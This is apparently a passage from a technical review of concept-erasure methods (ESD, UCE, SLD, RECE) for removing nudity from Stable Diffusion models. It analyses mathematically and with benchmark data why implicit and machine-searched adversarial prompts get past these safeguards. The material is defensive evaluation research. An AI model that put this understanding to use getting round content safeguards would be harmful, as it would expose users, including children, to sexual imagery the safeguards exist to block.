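At the same strength, $\eta = 3$, ESD-u removed about twice as many flagged images as ESD-x. Even at its lowest strength, ESD-u removed more of them than ESD-x did at three times that strength.

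The paper's main result is based on NudeNet's count of images with exposed body parts, using one image per I2P prompt. ESD-u with $\eta = 1$ reduced the count from 796 to 134, or by 83%. According to the paper, this was a larger reduction than either SLD or Stable Diffusion 2.0 achieved. The combined classifiers in the table are less favourable to ESD, since SLD at Max scores lower than every version of it. Which method looks best therefore depends on the setting and the detector.

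Stronger erasure did more damage to other content. With $\eta$ at 1, 3 and 10, ESD-u removed 83%, 88% and 92% of the nudity, while an image classifier's accuracy on pictures of ten kinds of harmless object fell by 7%, 14% and 34%. Raising $\eta$ above 1 therefore removed only a little more nudity but reduced accuracy much further. FID for everyday scenes improved slightly at $\eta = 1$, from 14.50 to 13.68. The researchers suggest this is because the real pictures in the comparison contain no nudity.

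After ESD-u erased "church", a classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the images, down from 73.8%. In some images the crosses were gone but the building remained. Erasing "French horn" reduced recognition of the horn from 99.6% to 0.4%, but accuracy on the other nine objects also fell, from 75.8% to 49.4%.

Gandikota and colleagues also tested whether erasure carries over to different wordings. They used ESD-x to erase five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, one at a time, none of which contained its name. In 100 images generated from prompts that did name it, the original model drew the tower 79 times and the edited models 38 times on average. Erasing the name and prompting with the descriptions gave similar results. They concluded that ESD responds to meaning and does not overfit to specific words. That is partly right, because the effect spread beyond the erased phrase. But the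 edited models still drew the tower nearly half as often as the original, and a landmark with a single name and a handful of well-known descriptions is a much easier case than nudity.

Later accounts of ESD do not always distinguish between its variants. The SafeGen paper by Li and colleagues describes ESD as an edit to cross-attention, which is true only of ESD-x. A test result for "ESD" on nudity therefore means little unless the researchers state which variant they used, because ESD's developers advised against using ESD-x to erase nudity.

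### UCE: solving for new keys and values

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), needs no training. It edits only the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn the text embedding into the keys and values of cross-attention. Because these are linear projections, UCE can calculate the best new matrix directly.

Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be one of the original matrices and $W$ its replacement. The developer supplies a set $E$ of concepts to edit, with embeddings $c_i$, and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve, with embeddings $c_j$. Each concept in $E$ has a target output $v_i^*$. The new matrix should make this sum as small as possible:

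$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum penalises edited concepts whose output misses the target. The second penalises any change to the preserved ones. To erase an artist's style, the researchers use the original output for a general word such as "art" as the target. For nudity, the target is the original output for the empty prompt, with embedding $c_0$:

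$$v_i^* = W^{\text{old}} c_0$$

This is the clearest case of embedding neutralisation, because the word receives the key and value of an empty prompt. The researchers call this use "moderation" and use "erasing" only for styles and objects.

At the minimum, the derivative of the sum with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} 2\,(W c_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} 2\,(W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j)\,c_j^\top = 0$$

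Collecting the terms with $W$ on one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the closed-form solution, a formula that yields the answer in one calculation:

$$W = \left(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^\top\right)\left(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\right)^{-1}$$

A toy case with two-number embeddings shows how it works. Let "rain" be (1, 0), "street" (0, 1) and the empty prompt (0.1, 0.1), and let $W^{\text{old}}$ be the single row (2, 3). The original outputs are 2 for "rain", 3 for "street" and 0.5 for the empty prompt. If the developer wants to neutralise "rain" and preserve "street", the first bracket is (0.5, 3) and the second is the identity matrix, so $W = (0.5, 3)$. The output for "rain" is now 0.5, the same as for the empty prompt, and the output for "street" is still 3.

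The edit also changes words that were not listed for erasure. If the embedding of "drizzle" is (0.8, 0.3), its output falls from 2.5 to 1.3. A word's output changes only to the extent that its embedding points in the same direction as that of "rain", so a phrase that implies rain without naming it may keep most of its old output.

In a real model, the embeddings have many more dimensions than the developer has concepts to list, so the second bracket would have no inverse. The method adds one preservation term for each dimension to make the bracket invertible, which also keeps the new matrix close to the old one. If a concept has several tokens, the method matches its last token to the last token of the target. The edit takes less than a minute.

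### What UCE removed

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues generated one image per I2P prompt and counted those that NudeNet classified as nude. UCE reduced the number by 49%, about as much as ESD-x, and ESD-u reduced it by 64%. This is a second comparison in which changing the other layers removed more nudity than changing cross-attention, although three members of the original ESD team, including Gandikota, worked on it.

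The 64% for ESD-u is 19 points below the 83% in the ESD paper, even though both tests used I2P and NudeNet on what appears to be the same method. The teams may have counted different body parts or used different thresholds. The gap is a reason not to compare percentages across papers too closely.

UCE did less harm to unrelated images than ESD-x or ESD-u. For everyday scenes, its images differed from the original model's by an LPIPS score of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for ESD-x and 0.23 for ESD-u. LPIPS approximates how different two pictures look to a person. UCE's images also matched their captions almost as well as the original model's did.

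UCE also erased named objects more effectively than ESD-u. The researchers erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and generated 500 images of each. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of the images from UCE, 12.6% of those from ESD-u and 78.2% of those from the original model. Accuracy on the objects they had not erased was 79.8% for UCE and 63.2% for ESD-u.

UCE erased objects better than ESD-u when the prompt named them, but it did worse at erasing nudity on I2P, where many prompts do not name the target. This is what one would expect if cross-attention edits depend on the word being present. The comparison is not controlled, however, because objects and nudity differ in other ways too.

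A developer could respond by adding more phrases to the set $E$. The researchers used artists' names to test how many phrases could be erased. Image quality held up after they erased 100 artists, but erasing 500 raised FID from 14.49 to 72.40.

### Claims of permanence

In 2022 Schramowski and colleagues wrote that strong enough settings could reduce inappropriate content to zero. At the Max setting they measured 9% across all of I2P, and attributed most of that to classifier error. They still recommended also using the safety checker in sensitive applications, such as those for children.

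In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Gandikota and colleagues claim that ESD removes concepts permanently and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". They are more cautious in the introduction, where they say only that users cannot easily circumvent it, and on the project's website, where they call the method "not easy to circumvent".

"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" concludes that developers can safely distribute weights edited with ESD because, unlike a filter or SLD's correction, ESD has no separate part that a user can switch off. That difference is real, but it rules out only one way around the defence. Some prompts may still produce the content, and further training may bring it back.

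The ESD experiments did not test either possibility. I2P is a fixed set of prompts that people wrote before ESD existed, so none of them were trying to get past it. NudeNet still found exposed body parts in 134 of the edited model's images. Some of these may be false alarms, but the number is hard to reconcile with the wording of the abstract.

All the results above also come from models of that period, Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2.0. Later researchers tested the claims with adversarial prompts and retraining. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that traditional concept erasure can backfire on newer architectures.

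## Why an edit tied to a word misses prompts that only imply it

An edit that neutralises "nudity" may also weaken close synonyms that the developer never listed, as in the "drizzle" example. Li and colleagues note this, and argue that erasure fails on implicit prompts because some phrases have a sexual association but embeddings very different from those of the erased words. The edit barely affects such phrases, so the model still draws what they suggest.

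They illustrate this with three prompts, each of which got past a safety filter, a model trained on filtered pictures, SLD and ESD. Three prompts can't establish that distance in embedding space was the reason. The account also needs a small correction for SLD, which compares noise predictions, so the distance between embeddings affects it only indirectly.

Several kinds of phrase can imply sexual content without naming it. Li and colleagues mention the names of people known for sexual films and words that have both an innocent and a sexual sense. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds metaphors and associations, and *DSS* (2026) adds compositional prompts, whose meaning comes from a combination of words. Neither an erasure list nor a keyword filter can cover all of these. Some associations come only from the training pictures, as with the country names that produced nudity in the SLD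 team's test.

### How far one edit reaches

For an edit like UCE's, we can calculate how much a change made for one word affects any other prompt. Let $e$ be the embedding of the erased word, $v^*$ the output that the developer wants for it, and $W_{\text{old}}$ the original key or value matrix. If the developer lists nothing to preserve, the method looks for the matrix $W$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

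$$\lVert We - v^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W - W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

The second term is the sum of the squared changes to all the matrix entries, weighted by $\lambda$. Gandikota and colleagues show in the UCE paper that their general formula reduces to this case when it preserves only the axes of the embedding space.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero. Writing $\Delta$ for the change $W - W_{\text{old}}$ and collecting terms gives

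$$\Delta\,(ee^\top + \lambda I) = (v^* - W_{\text{old}}e)\,e^\top.$$

Multiplying $e^\top$ by the bracket on the left only rescales it, by the factor $\lambda + \lVert e\rVert^2$. The solution is therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - W_{\text{old}}e)\,e^\top}{\lambda + \lVert e\rVert^2},$$

and the output for a prompt embedding $c$ changes by

$$\Delta c = (v^* - W_{\text{old}}e)\;\frac{e\cdot c}{\lambda + \lVert e\rVert^2}.$$

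The vector in front is the same for every prompt, and the fraction determines how much of it applies to a particular prompt, regardless of what that prompt makes the model draw. For the erased word itself, the fraction is close to 1 if $\lambda$ is small. For another embedding of the same length, it shrinks with the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. If a prompt's embedding is at right angles to the erased word's, the edit doesn't change it at all, however strong the edit is.

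Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how far the effects of erasure spread. They generated 500 images of each of 25 kinds of object, in five groups such as dogs and musical instruments, before and after erasing a concept. Erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, made the model much worse at drawing other dogs but hardly affected most other objects. Erasing nudity also had little effect on the 25 objects. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes, which the model drew worse whatever the researchers erased. Even before erasure, it drew these two recognisably only about 60% of the time.

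This fits the formula, which predicts strong effects nearby and weak ones far away. But Bui and colleagues also found that erasing concept A could harm concept B more than erasing B harmed A. For embeddings of equal length, the fraction in the formula is the same whichever concept is erased, so the formula alone can't explain the difference.

### An invented example

Suppose again that a developer wants to erase rain. The numbers in this example are invented. Each embedding has two numbers, $W_{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, "rain" is $e = (1, 0)$, the target is $v^* = (0, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. A later layer detects rain by multiplying the two output numbers by 0.8 and 0.6 and adding the results.

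The formula gives a new matrix that multiplies the first number by 0.09 and leaves the second unchanged. The table shows the later layer's rain signal for three prompts.

| Prompt | Embedding | Signal before | Signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rain" | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| "downpour" | (0.95, 0.31) | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Umbrellas and puddles | (0.2, 0.98) | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The edit removes nearly all of the signal for "rain" and almost three quarters of the signal for "downpour", which the developer never listed. The sentence about umbrellas and puddles keeps four fifths of its signal. Its embedding is about 78 degrees away from that of "rain", but the later layer's weights point roughly midway between the two embeddings, so that layer responded almost equally to both before the edit.

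A stronger edit hardly helps. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the signal for "rain" disappears, but the signal for the umbrella sentence is still 0.59. With a target of $(-1, 0)$, which pushes the word away from rain much as ESD does, the sentence's signal is still 0.46.

The example is simplified. A real prompt has many tokens, and the U-Net has many cross-attention layers, each with its own key and value matrices. The softmax is non-linear and shifts any attention the erased word loses to other tokens, and more non-linear steps follow. The formula also doesn't cover fine-tuned methods such as ESD, because they adjust many weights over many training steps and their effects can spread further than those of a single matrix edit. ESD's partial success with descriptions of the Eiffel Tower suggests that its effects do spread, but incompletely.

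The erased word in the example covers only part of the concept, and the later layer still responds to rain after the edit. In a real model, the text encoder also spreads a phrase's meaning across several vectors. These are three separate reasons an edit can fail, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### One word covers only part of a concept

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that a keyword is a "narrow point estimate" of a concept. People can describe the same visible thing by its name, category or appearance, and each description has its own embedding. After an edit erases the keyword, the other descriptions can still produce the thing. A keyword can also be too broad. "Man" and "woman" share many features, such as faces and bodies, so erasing one may damage the other.

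To show that a concept occupies a region of embedding space, the researchers added random noise to the embedding of "nudity" in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The nudity detector flagged 100 images without noise, 91 at a noise ratio of 0.3, 48 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.8, so the model doesn't need the exact embedding to produce nudity. However, this test covers only embeddings close to the word's own, and an edit to the word should affect many of those too. Implicit prompts are a problem mainly because their embeddings lie further away.

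Pham and colleagues ran a more direct test on the video-game character Mario. They erased his name with five methods and then tried increasingly complex prompts, the last of which described him without naming him. A vision-language model, which can compare pictures and follow written instructions, rated how much each image resembled Mario. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower means better erasure. AP, AGE and ACE are newer methods that fine-tune the image model, and AGE comes from Bui and colleagues' paper.

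| Method | Name alone | Name plus another character | Name omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.63 | 17.25 | 77.25 |
| ESD | 9.75 | 17.88 | 48.50 |
| AP | 6.13 | 15.13 | 38.13 |
| AGE | 7.38 | 11.88 | 15.38 |
| ACE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.38 |

UCE and ESD did equally well on the bare name, but UCE did much worse when the prompt omitted the name. Given the geometry, we would expect this from an edit confined to two linear projections. All the images in the last column came from variations on one description of one character, so the exact figures may not hold for other concepts.

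ACE also started from a keyword and still scored almost zero on Mario, so an edit that starts from a word doesn't have to stay tied to it. But ACE had the worst score of the five methods, 29.45, at erasing ten celebrities at once, so its success with Mario may not extend to other concepts.

Four of the five methods also erased Mario less effectively when the prompt named another character alongside him. When the researchers erased five kinds of object together, ESD kept the object out of a classifier's top five guesses for 93.4% of short prompts that named it, but for only 64.4% to 77.4% of prompts that placed it in a scene. UCE showed no such decline. Training on one short phrase may therefore fail to cover longer sentences, even when they contain that phrase.

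Pham and colleagues propose to erase a set of prompts instead of a word. Their method, Diversified Unlearning, puts the unwanted concept into many everyday contexts and pairs each with the same context around a harmless replacement. For fine-tuned methods, training then reduces the average of

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{k,\text{bad}}, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_{k,\text{safe}}, t)\rVert^2$$

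over the contexts $k$. Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $c_{k,\text{bad}}$ is the embedding of a context with the unwanted concept in it, and $c_{k,\text{safe}}$ is the embedding of the same context with the replacement. For UCE, the method instead mixes a small amount of related embeddings into the erased one.

On I2P, the nudity detector counted 743 exposed body parts in the original model's images. Diversification lowered the count from 377 to 212 for ESD and from 253 to 196 for UCE, but raised it from 39 to 49 for ACE.

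But the training prompts for nudity all combine the word itself with different subjects, so they cover longer explicit prompts better than implicit ones. The Mario test supports this. Without the name in the prompt, diversification worsened UCE's score from 77.25 to 84.63 and ESD's from 48.50 to 59.13, though AP and AGE improved to 33.75 and 9.38. Pham and colleagues make a good case that erasing one word is too narrow, but their remedy widens the erased region mostly around that word.

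### The text encoder spreads meaning across the prompt

Even a perfect edit to a word's own vector can leave the word's meaning elsewhere in the prompt, because the vectors after it absorb some of that meaning. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector at "puppy" in a prompt with the one at the final end-of-text token, and the model still drew a puppy.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 always works with 77 tokens and fills the unused places with copies of the end-of-text token, so a prompt of ten tokens comes with 66 of these copies. When Chen and colleagues set the attention to the end-of-text token to zero, the content of the picture changed drastically. They conclude that the token's vectors carry the meaning of the whole prompt and strongly influence the most noticeable parts of the picture.

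UCE's new matrix also acts on these vectors, but changes them only as far as they point in the erased word's direction. In the invented example, suppose a prompt names rain and its end-of-text vector is (0.2, 0.98). If the later layer weights the word's vector and the end-of-text vector equally, the signal falls from 0.77 to 0.34. Even this explicit prompt keeps more than two fifths of its signal, although the edit removes almost all the signal from the word's own vector.

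An implicit prompt contains no unwanted word to edit, but its ordinary words can still combine in the end-of-text vectors to suggest a particular kind of picture. CLIP's training encourages this, because it compares a picture with the vector at the end of its caption. Two captions that tend to accompany similar pictures should therefore get similar final vectors, even if they have no words in common. The puppy test shows that vectors other than the word's own can be enough to produce the object. It doesn't directly show that ordinary words can suggest the object by themselves, because its prompt originally contained the word.

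This is also a reason to doubt that a longer list of keywords would be enough. Chen and colleagues recommend editing the end-of-text vector instead, so that the edit targets the meaning of a whole sentence. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) describes prompt-based erasure methods in general as tied to the prompts used during erasure, and notes that even methods that weaken attention to the concept can fail when a prompt has a similar meaning.

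### The image layers still know the concept

UCE does not change the self-attention and convolutional layers, which learned from the training pictures what bodies look like. In the invented example, the later layer's weights of 0.8 and 0.6 represent these layers. Setting those weights to zero would remove the rain signal for every prompt, but editing the word "rain" does not change them.

If an implicit prompt has moved the latent towards the outline of an undressed body, even the model's unconditional prediction, which doesn't use the prompt, may help complete the body, because the model learned to complete such images during training.

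Li and colleagues tested how much the text-free prediction matters by changing it while keeping the prompt's embedding the same. The resulting pictures were hard to interpret and no longer matched the prompt, which confirms that the text alone doesn't determine the content. But the pictures weren't specifically about nudity, so on their own they don't show how strongly the image layers favour nudity once a prompt has hinted at it.

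The order in which a picture forms also helps implicit prompts get past erasure. Lu and colleagues describe the early steps as producing a general outline that could still become many different things, with the details appearing after a turning point. *DSS* suggests that an implied meaning may become visible only as denoising amplifies it. If so, a weak hint in the text embedding could be enough to produce the erased concept, since guidance strengthens the hint at every step and the image layers fill in the rest.

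ESD-u changes the image layers, which may be why it removed more nudity than ESD-x on I2P. But its training uses the word "nudity", so it mainly changes how these layers behave on images generated from that word. We can't tell from good results on a fixed set of prompts whether the layers have lost the concept or only respond to it less often.

### Why erasing more phrases damages harmless prompts

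Erasing the implicit phrases too can reduce their rain signal, but it can also damage harmless prompts. Suppose the developer in the invented example adds the umbrella sentence to the edit, with the same target of (0, 0). Its rain signal falls from 0.60 to 0.06. Now take the harmless prompt "a desert at noon", with the embedding (0.6, −0.8). The later layer detects no rain in it, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Yet the length of its output falls from 1.00 before any edit to 0.80 after the edit to "rain" and 0.11 after the second edit, so nearly all the information about the desert is lost too.

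This happens because the two erased embeddings span the whole plane, so the desert's embedding is a weighted sum of them. A linear layer that sends both to zero also sends every weighted sum of them to zero. Adding the desert to the list of preserved concepts would only force a compromise between erasing and preserving. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room, but each erased phrase whose embedding points in a new direction uses up some of it.

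This helps explain the damage that Gandikota and colleagues found after erasing 500 artists with UCE. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, fell from 31.32 to 21.06, and to 16.79 with 1,000 artists erased. The captions described everyday scenes, most of which had nothing to do with art. A preservation list helps, but it may have to be very long. When the researchers erased only 10 artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to keep the effect on the remaining artists close to zero.

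Sexual content is a harder case because the phrases that imply it are mostly made up of words that also have harmless uses. Pham and colleagues warn that erasing the embedding of a whole sentence with a method like UCE also erases what it shares with innocent sentences, such as a person smiling or waving. They measured a related effect when they erased ten celebrities. Raising the share of context mixed into the erased embeddings from 0.1% to 10% improved the erasure score only from 2.83 to 2.53, but the score for drawing other celebrities, where higher is better, fell from 24.40 to 13.10.

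Fine-tuned methods can erase more of a concept without matching everyday captions less well. In the nudity experiment, the diversified version of ESD removed more nudity than the original and matched them slightly better, while diversifying UCE lowered its CLIP score from 31.27 to 29.30. A fine-tuned model can treat a combination of words differently from the words taken separately, which a single linear projection cannot do.

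A nearer target also means a smaller change for every other prompt, because the vector in front in the formula for $\Delta c$ is the difference between the erased word's old output and its new one. In experiments, Bui and colleagues found that replacing the English springer with another breed preserved other concepts better than replacing it with an empty prompt. Replacing a concept with its own synonym did even less damage, but it also failed to erase the concept properly.

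In the invented example, the developer could avoid the damage by erasing the direction (0.8, 0.6), which the later layer responds to. The signals for "rain" and for the umbrella sentence would both fall to 0.07, and the desert would not change. No word in the example has that embedding, so a developer working from a list of words would never find it. In Stable Diffusion, many layers take the text as input, each with its own weights, so erasing one direction is unlikely to be enough for all of them.

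## How often erased models fail on implicit and adversarial prompts

The geometry suggests that an edit made for one word will miss many prompts that avoid the word, but we can't work out how many from the geometry alone. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured how often erasure fails for harmless objects. They erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. For each kind, they generated 150 images from short explicit prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. They then repeated the test with adversarial prompts from an automated search. They used an object detector to check whether the erased object was in the picture.

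| Model | Explicit prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no defence | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

The adversarial prompts worked no better than the explicit ones on the original model, so their advantage comes entirely from getting past the erasure. They multiplied ESD's failure rate by 2.5 and doubled UCE's. Receler, a later method that includes adversarial prompts in its training, had the same average failure rate on both kinds of prompt.

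The changes differed widely between objects. ESD's rate for birds rose from 10% to 69%, but its rate for frogs rose only from 19% to 32%. UCE's rate for airplanes rose from 36% to 71%, while its rate for deer barely changed. Even Receler's rate for automobiles rose from 51% to 79%, and its average stayed level only because most other objects appeared less often. Weng and colleagues suggest that automobiles are hard to erase because they vary so much in appearance. If that is right, nudity should be hard to erase for the same reason.

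Weng and colleagues also tried two inputs other than text: an embedding learned from a picture of the erased object, and a starting latent calculated from one. When they used the erased model's own weights to learn the embeddings, the object appeared in 91.1% of images for ESD, 90.4% for UCE and 56.0% for Receler. When they used starting latents with an empty prompt, it appeared in more than 92% of images for all three methods. These rates are not comparable with those for text, because a latent calculated from a picture of an airplane already contains much of the airplane. Users of a service that accepts only typed prompts cannot supply either input.

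*M-ErasureBench* compares prompts that name the object with prompts found by a search, so it measures resistance to deliberate attack. It does not test natural implicit prompts, such as an ordinary user's description of a scene.

### The test sets for nudity

Five sets of prompts are common in tests of nudity erasure. I2P contains prompts that people wrote to get pictures they wanted, and using it requires no access to the model beyond typing. Ring-A-Bell's prompts come from a machine search that requires access to a text encoder but not to the defended model. MMA-Diffusion's search requires much the same access and produces prompts without openly sexual words. P4D's search requires access to the defended model's weights. UnlearnDiffAtk requires the same access and starts from prompts that people wrote.

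Anyone who downloads an edited model has its weights, so the stronger assumption is realistic for openly distributed models. An attacker targeting a hosted service would have to search for prompts on another model and hope they work on the hosted one too. But the search needs to succeed only once, because anyone can reuse a prompt after it has been found.

### Machine-searched prompts

In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared older defences with their own, which steers parts of the image during generation. They tested every defence on four of these sets, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. A vision-language model classified each image as safe, a partial violation, a full violation, or not relevant. For nudity, "not relevant" means that the image contains no recognisable person. The table gives the share of full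 violations.

| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk (142 prompts) | Ring-A-Bell (79) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) | P4D (151) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.1% | 50.6% | 63.8% | 74.2% |
| ESD | 9.2% | 13.9% | 23.9% | 31.1% |
| UCE | 16.2% | 49.4% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| SLD, medium | 16.9% | 60.8% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| SLD, Max | 6.3% | 31.6% | 46.1% | 25.8% |

ESD removed between 58% and 73% of the full violations, depending on the set. In its developers' test on I2P, it removed 83% of the images with exposed body parts. ESD therefore appears to do worse on prompts found by search, although the two tests used different judges. UCE halved the violations on UnlearnDiffAtk but made almost no difference on Ring-A-Bell or MMA-Diffusion.

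For objects, by contrast, UCE withstood a search like Ring-A-Bell's better than ESD did in *M-ErasureBench*. UCE's developers had found the same contrast between named objects and nudity. A good score on objects is therefore weak evidence that a method will erase nudity.

The medium setting of SLD did slightly worse than no defence on two of the sets. At SLD's weakest setting, 73.0% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts produced a full violation, 9 percentage points more than with no defence. With 1,000 prompts, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A difference in the software that ran the two versions might explain it, but the figures don't show whether it does.

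Kil and colleagues count partial violations as safe, because they think that stricter scoring would be too punitive. This makes a large difference to the result for ESD:

| Full or partial violations | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.4% | 75.9% | 87.4% | 92.1% |
| ESD | 38.8% | 44.3% | 53.6% | 81.4% |

ESD failed on fewer than a third of the P4D prompts under the lenient count, but on four fifths under the strict count. It had mostly turned full violations into partial ones. A provider of a children's service would presumably need the strict count.

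The table lists the same number of prompts per set for every method, which suggests that Kil and colleagues used fixed lists and did not run a new search against each defended model. If so, the P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk columns understate how often an attacker with the weights could succeed, because those searches are designed to adapt to the model under attack. The Ring-A-Bell column is also imprecise because it covers only 79 prompts. ESD failed on 11 of them, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 8% to 23%.

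### Natural implicit prompts

The same researchers also tested some of the defences on I2P. For sexual content, they used the 60 prompts with the highest toxicity scores from Q16, the offensive-image classifier that the SLD team used. The original model produced 17 full violations. SLD produced 5 at its medium setting and none at Max, though 8 of the images at Max contained no recognisable person.

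SLD at Max therefore stopped every full violation from these human-written prompts but let through 46% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, with the same model and judge. An ordinary sentence that suggests nudity seems to push the noise prediction in much the same direction as the word "nudity" does, so SLD can correct it. A prompt found by automated search may push the prediction in a different direction that leads to a similar picture. A single failure rate for implicit and adversarial prompts would obscure this difference.

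UCE produced 20 full violations on the 60 prompts, 3 more than the original model. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that neutralising the word helped. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for UCE. In its test, which used a nudity detector, the attack success rate on I2P fell from 52% to 24%. This 54% reduction is close to the 49% that UCE's developers found.

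UCE did better in Kil and colleagues' test when the same edit also covered other subjects. Full violations from the sexual prompts fell from 20 to 14 when the edit included violence, to 9 when it also included shocking content, and to 4 when it covered seven subjects. Because violence is a separate subject from nudity, the additional edits probably helped by disturbing the cross-attention weights more widely. The number of images without a recognisable person also rose from 4 with the original edit to 8 with the seven-subject edit, which suggests that part of the improvement came from damage to the model.

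### Why the percentages disagree

Researchers cannot even agree on how often the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces nudity from I2P. The table collects the rates from four papers.

| Test | Prompts | What counts as a failure | Rate with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues (ESD) | All of I2P | Exposed body parts | 17% |
| Schramowski and colleagues | Sexual prompts | Either of two classifiers | 35% |
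| Sun and colleagues | I2P prompts | Nudity detector | 52% |
| Kil and colleagues | 60 sexual prompts | Full violation | 28% |
| Kil and colleagues | The same 60 | Full or partial violation | 62% |

These rates range from 17% to 62% for the same weights, and the choice of prompts explains some of the spread. Sun and colleagues presumably used a selection of I2P prompts, because their rate of 52% is hard to reconcile with the 17% that the ESD team found on the whole set.

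The measured failure rate also depends on the detector's threshold. NudeNet gives each body part it finds a score between 0 and 1, and researchers choose the minimum score that counts. Sun and colleagues chose 0.6. At that threshold, an image whose highest score is 0.55 counts as a success for the defence, but at 0.5 it would count as a failure. Papers also differ in which body parts they count. The SLD team counted only genitalia, while others also count breasts or buttocks. Some papers report the number of exposed body parts instead of the number of images, so one picture of a crowd can add several failures.

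Even for simple objects, the measured failure rate depends on the tool used to recognise them. Sun and colleagues and Weng and colleagues both used UCE to erase the ten object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For automobiles, Sun and colleagues report that a classifier still recognised the object in 4.7% of images, while the detector in *M-ErasureBench* found it in 44.0%. The prompts and edit settings may also have differed. One possible reason for the gap is that a classifier must choose one label per image. If the edit makes cars look more like trucks, the classifier may label the image "truck" while a detector set to find automobiles still finds one.

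Another problem is that a nudity detector counts meaningless noise as safe, so a defence can improve its score by damaging the model. Kil and colleagues introduced their "not relevant" class to catch such images. RECE, a later method that edits cross-attention with a formula much as UCE does, produced no full violations on Ring-A-Bell. But 45.6% of its images there contained no recognisable person, as did 28.5% on P4D. A test that only checked for nudity would have rated RECE as nearly perfect on both sets.

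Sun and colleagues' experiment with famous faces contains a more extreme case. After RECE had erased 50 celebrities, a face recogniser identified none of them, a perfect score for erasure. But the model had also lost much of its ability to draw anything. The recogniser identified only 36% of the images of celebrities who were supposed to remain, and FID on everyday captions was 219, compared with 20 for UCE.

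This problem lowers ESD's failure rate much less. In Kil and colleagues' tests, 4% to 8% of ESD's images lacked a recognisable person. Excluding those images would raise its failure rate on Ring-A-Bell from 13.9% to 15.0%.

A vision-language model can make finer distinctions than NudeNet, but it also makes mistakes. Kil and colleagues compared its answers with those of 20 people. The answers matched on 93.0% of 43 images for sexual content, and on 82.6% of 328 images across eight subjects. Agreement on nudity is good, but 43 images are too few to show how the model handles unusual styles or borderline poses. The choice of judge also matters more here because the people who proposed the defence designed the scoring.

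The ESD results are also uncertain because the tables in *M-ErasureBench* and the spatial-guidance paper don't specify which variant was used. One paper may have tested ESD-x and the other ESD-u.

Settings can matter as much as the variant. On MMA-Diffusion, Kil and colleagues and Sun and colleagues measured nearly the same rate for the original model (64% and 63%) but very different rates for UCE (65% and 38%). A difference in how they scored the original model can't fully explain that gap. They may have erased different phrases, preserved different concepts or scored UCE's images differently.

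Utility scores also vary between papers. UCE's FID is 11.45 in Kil and colleagues' comparison and 38.60 in Sun and colleagues' test of nudity erasure. The second figure comes from only 1,000 captions, and FID tends to be higher when calculated from fewer images. Comparisons between methods are therefore more reliable within one paper than between papers. A failure rate is also hard to interpret without the undefended model's rate.

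### Several text encoders

Newer open models receive their text differently from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) still has a U-Net with cross-attention, but it has two text encoders of the CLIP type and joins their vectors end to end. Each token's embedding is then $c = (c_1, c_2)$, and the erased word's is $e = (e_1, e_2)$. The fraction that determines how far an edit like UCE's reaches becomes

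$$\frac{e_1\cdot c_1 + e_2\cdot c_2}{\lambda + \lVert e_1\rVert^2 + \lVert e_2\rVert^2}.$$

In SDXL, a UCE edit affects a phrase more strongly the closer the two encoders together place it to the erased word. If the encoders produce vectors of similar length and only one places the phrase near the word, the edit is about half as strong. Developers can therefore apply UCE to SDXL much as before, but it will probably miss implicit prompts for the same reason.

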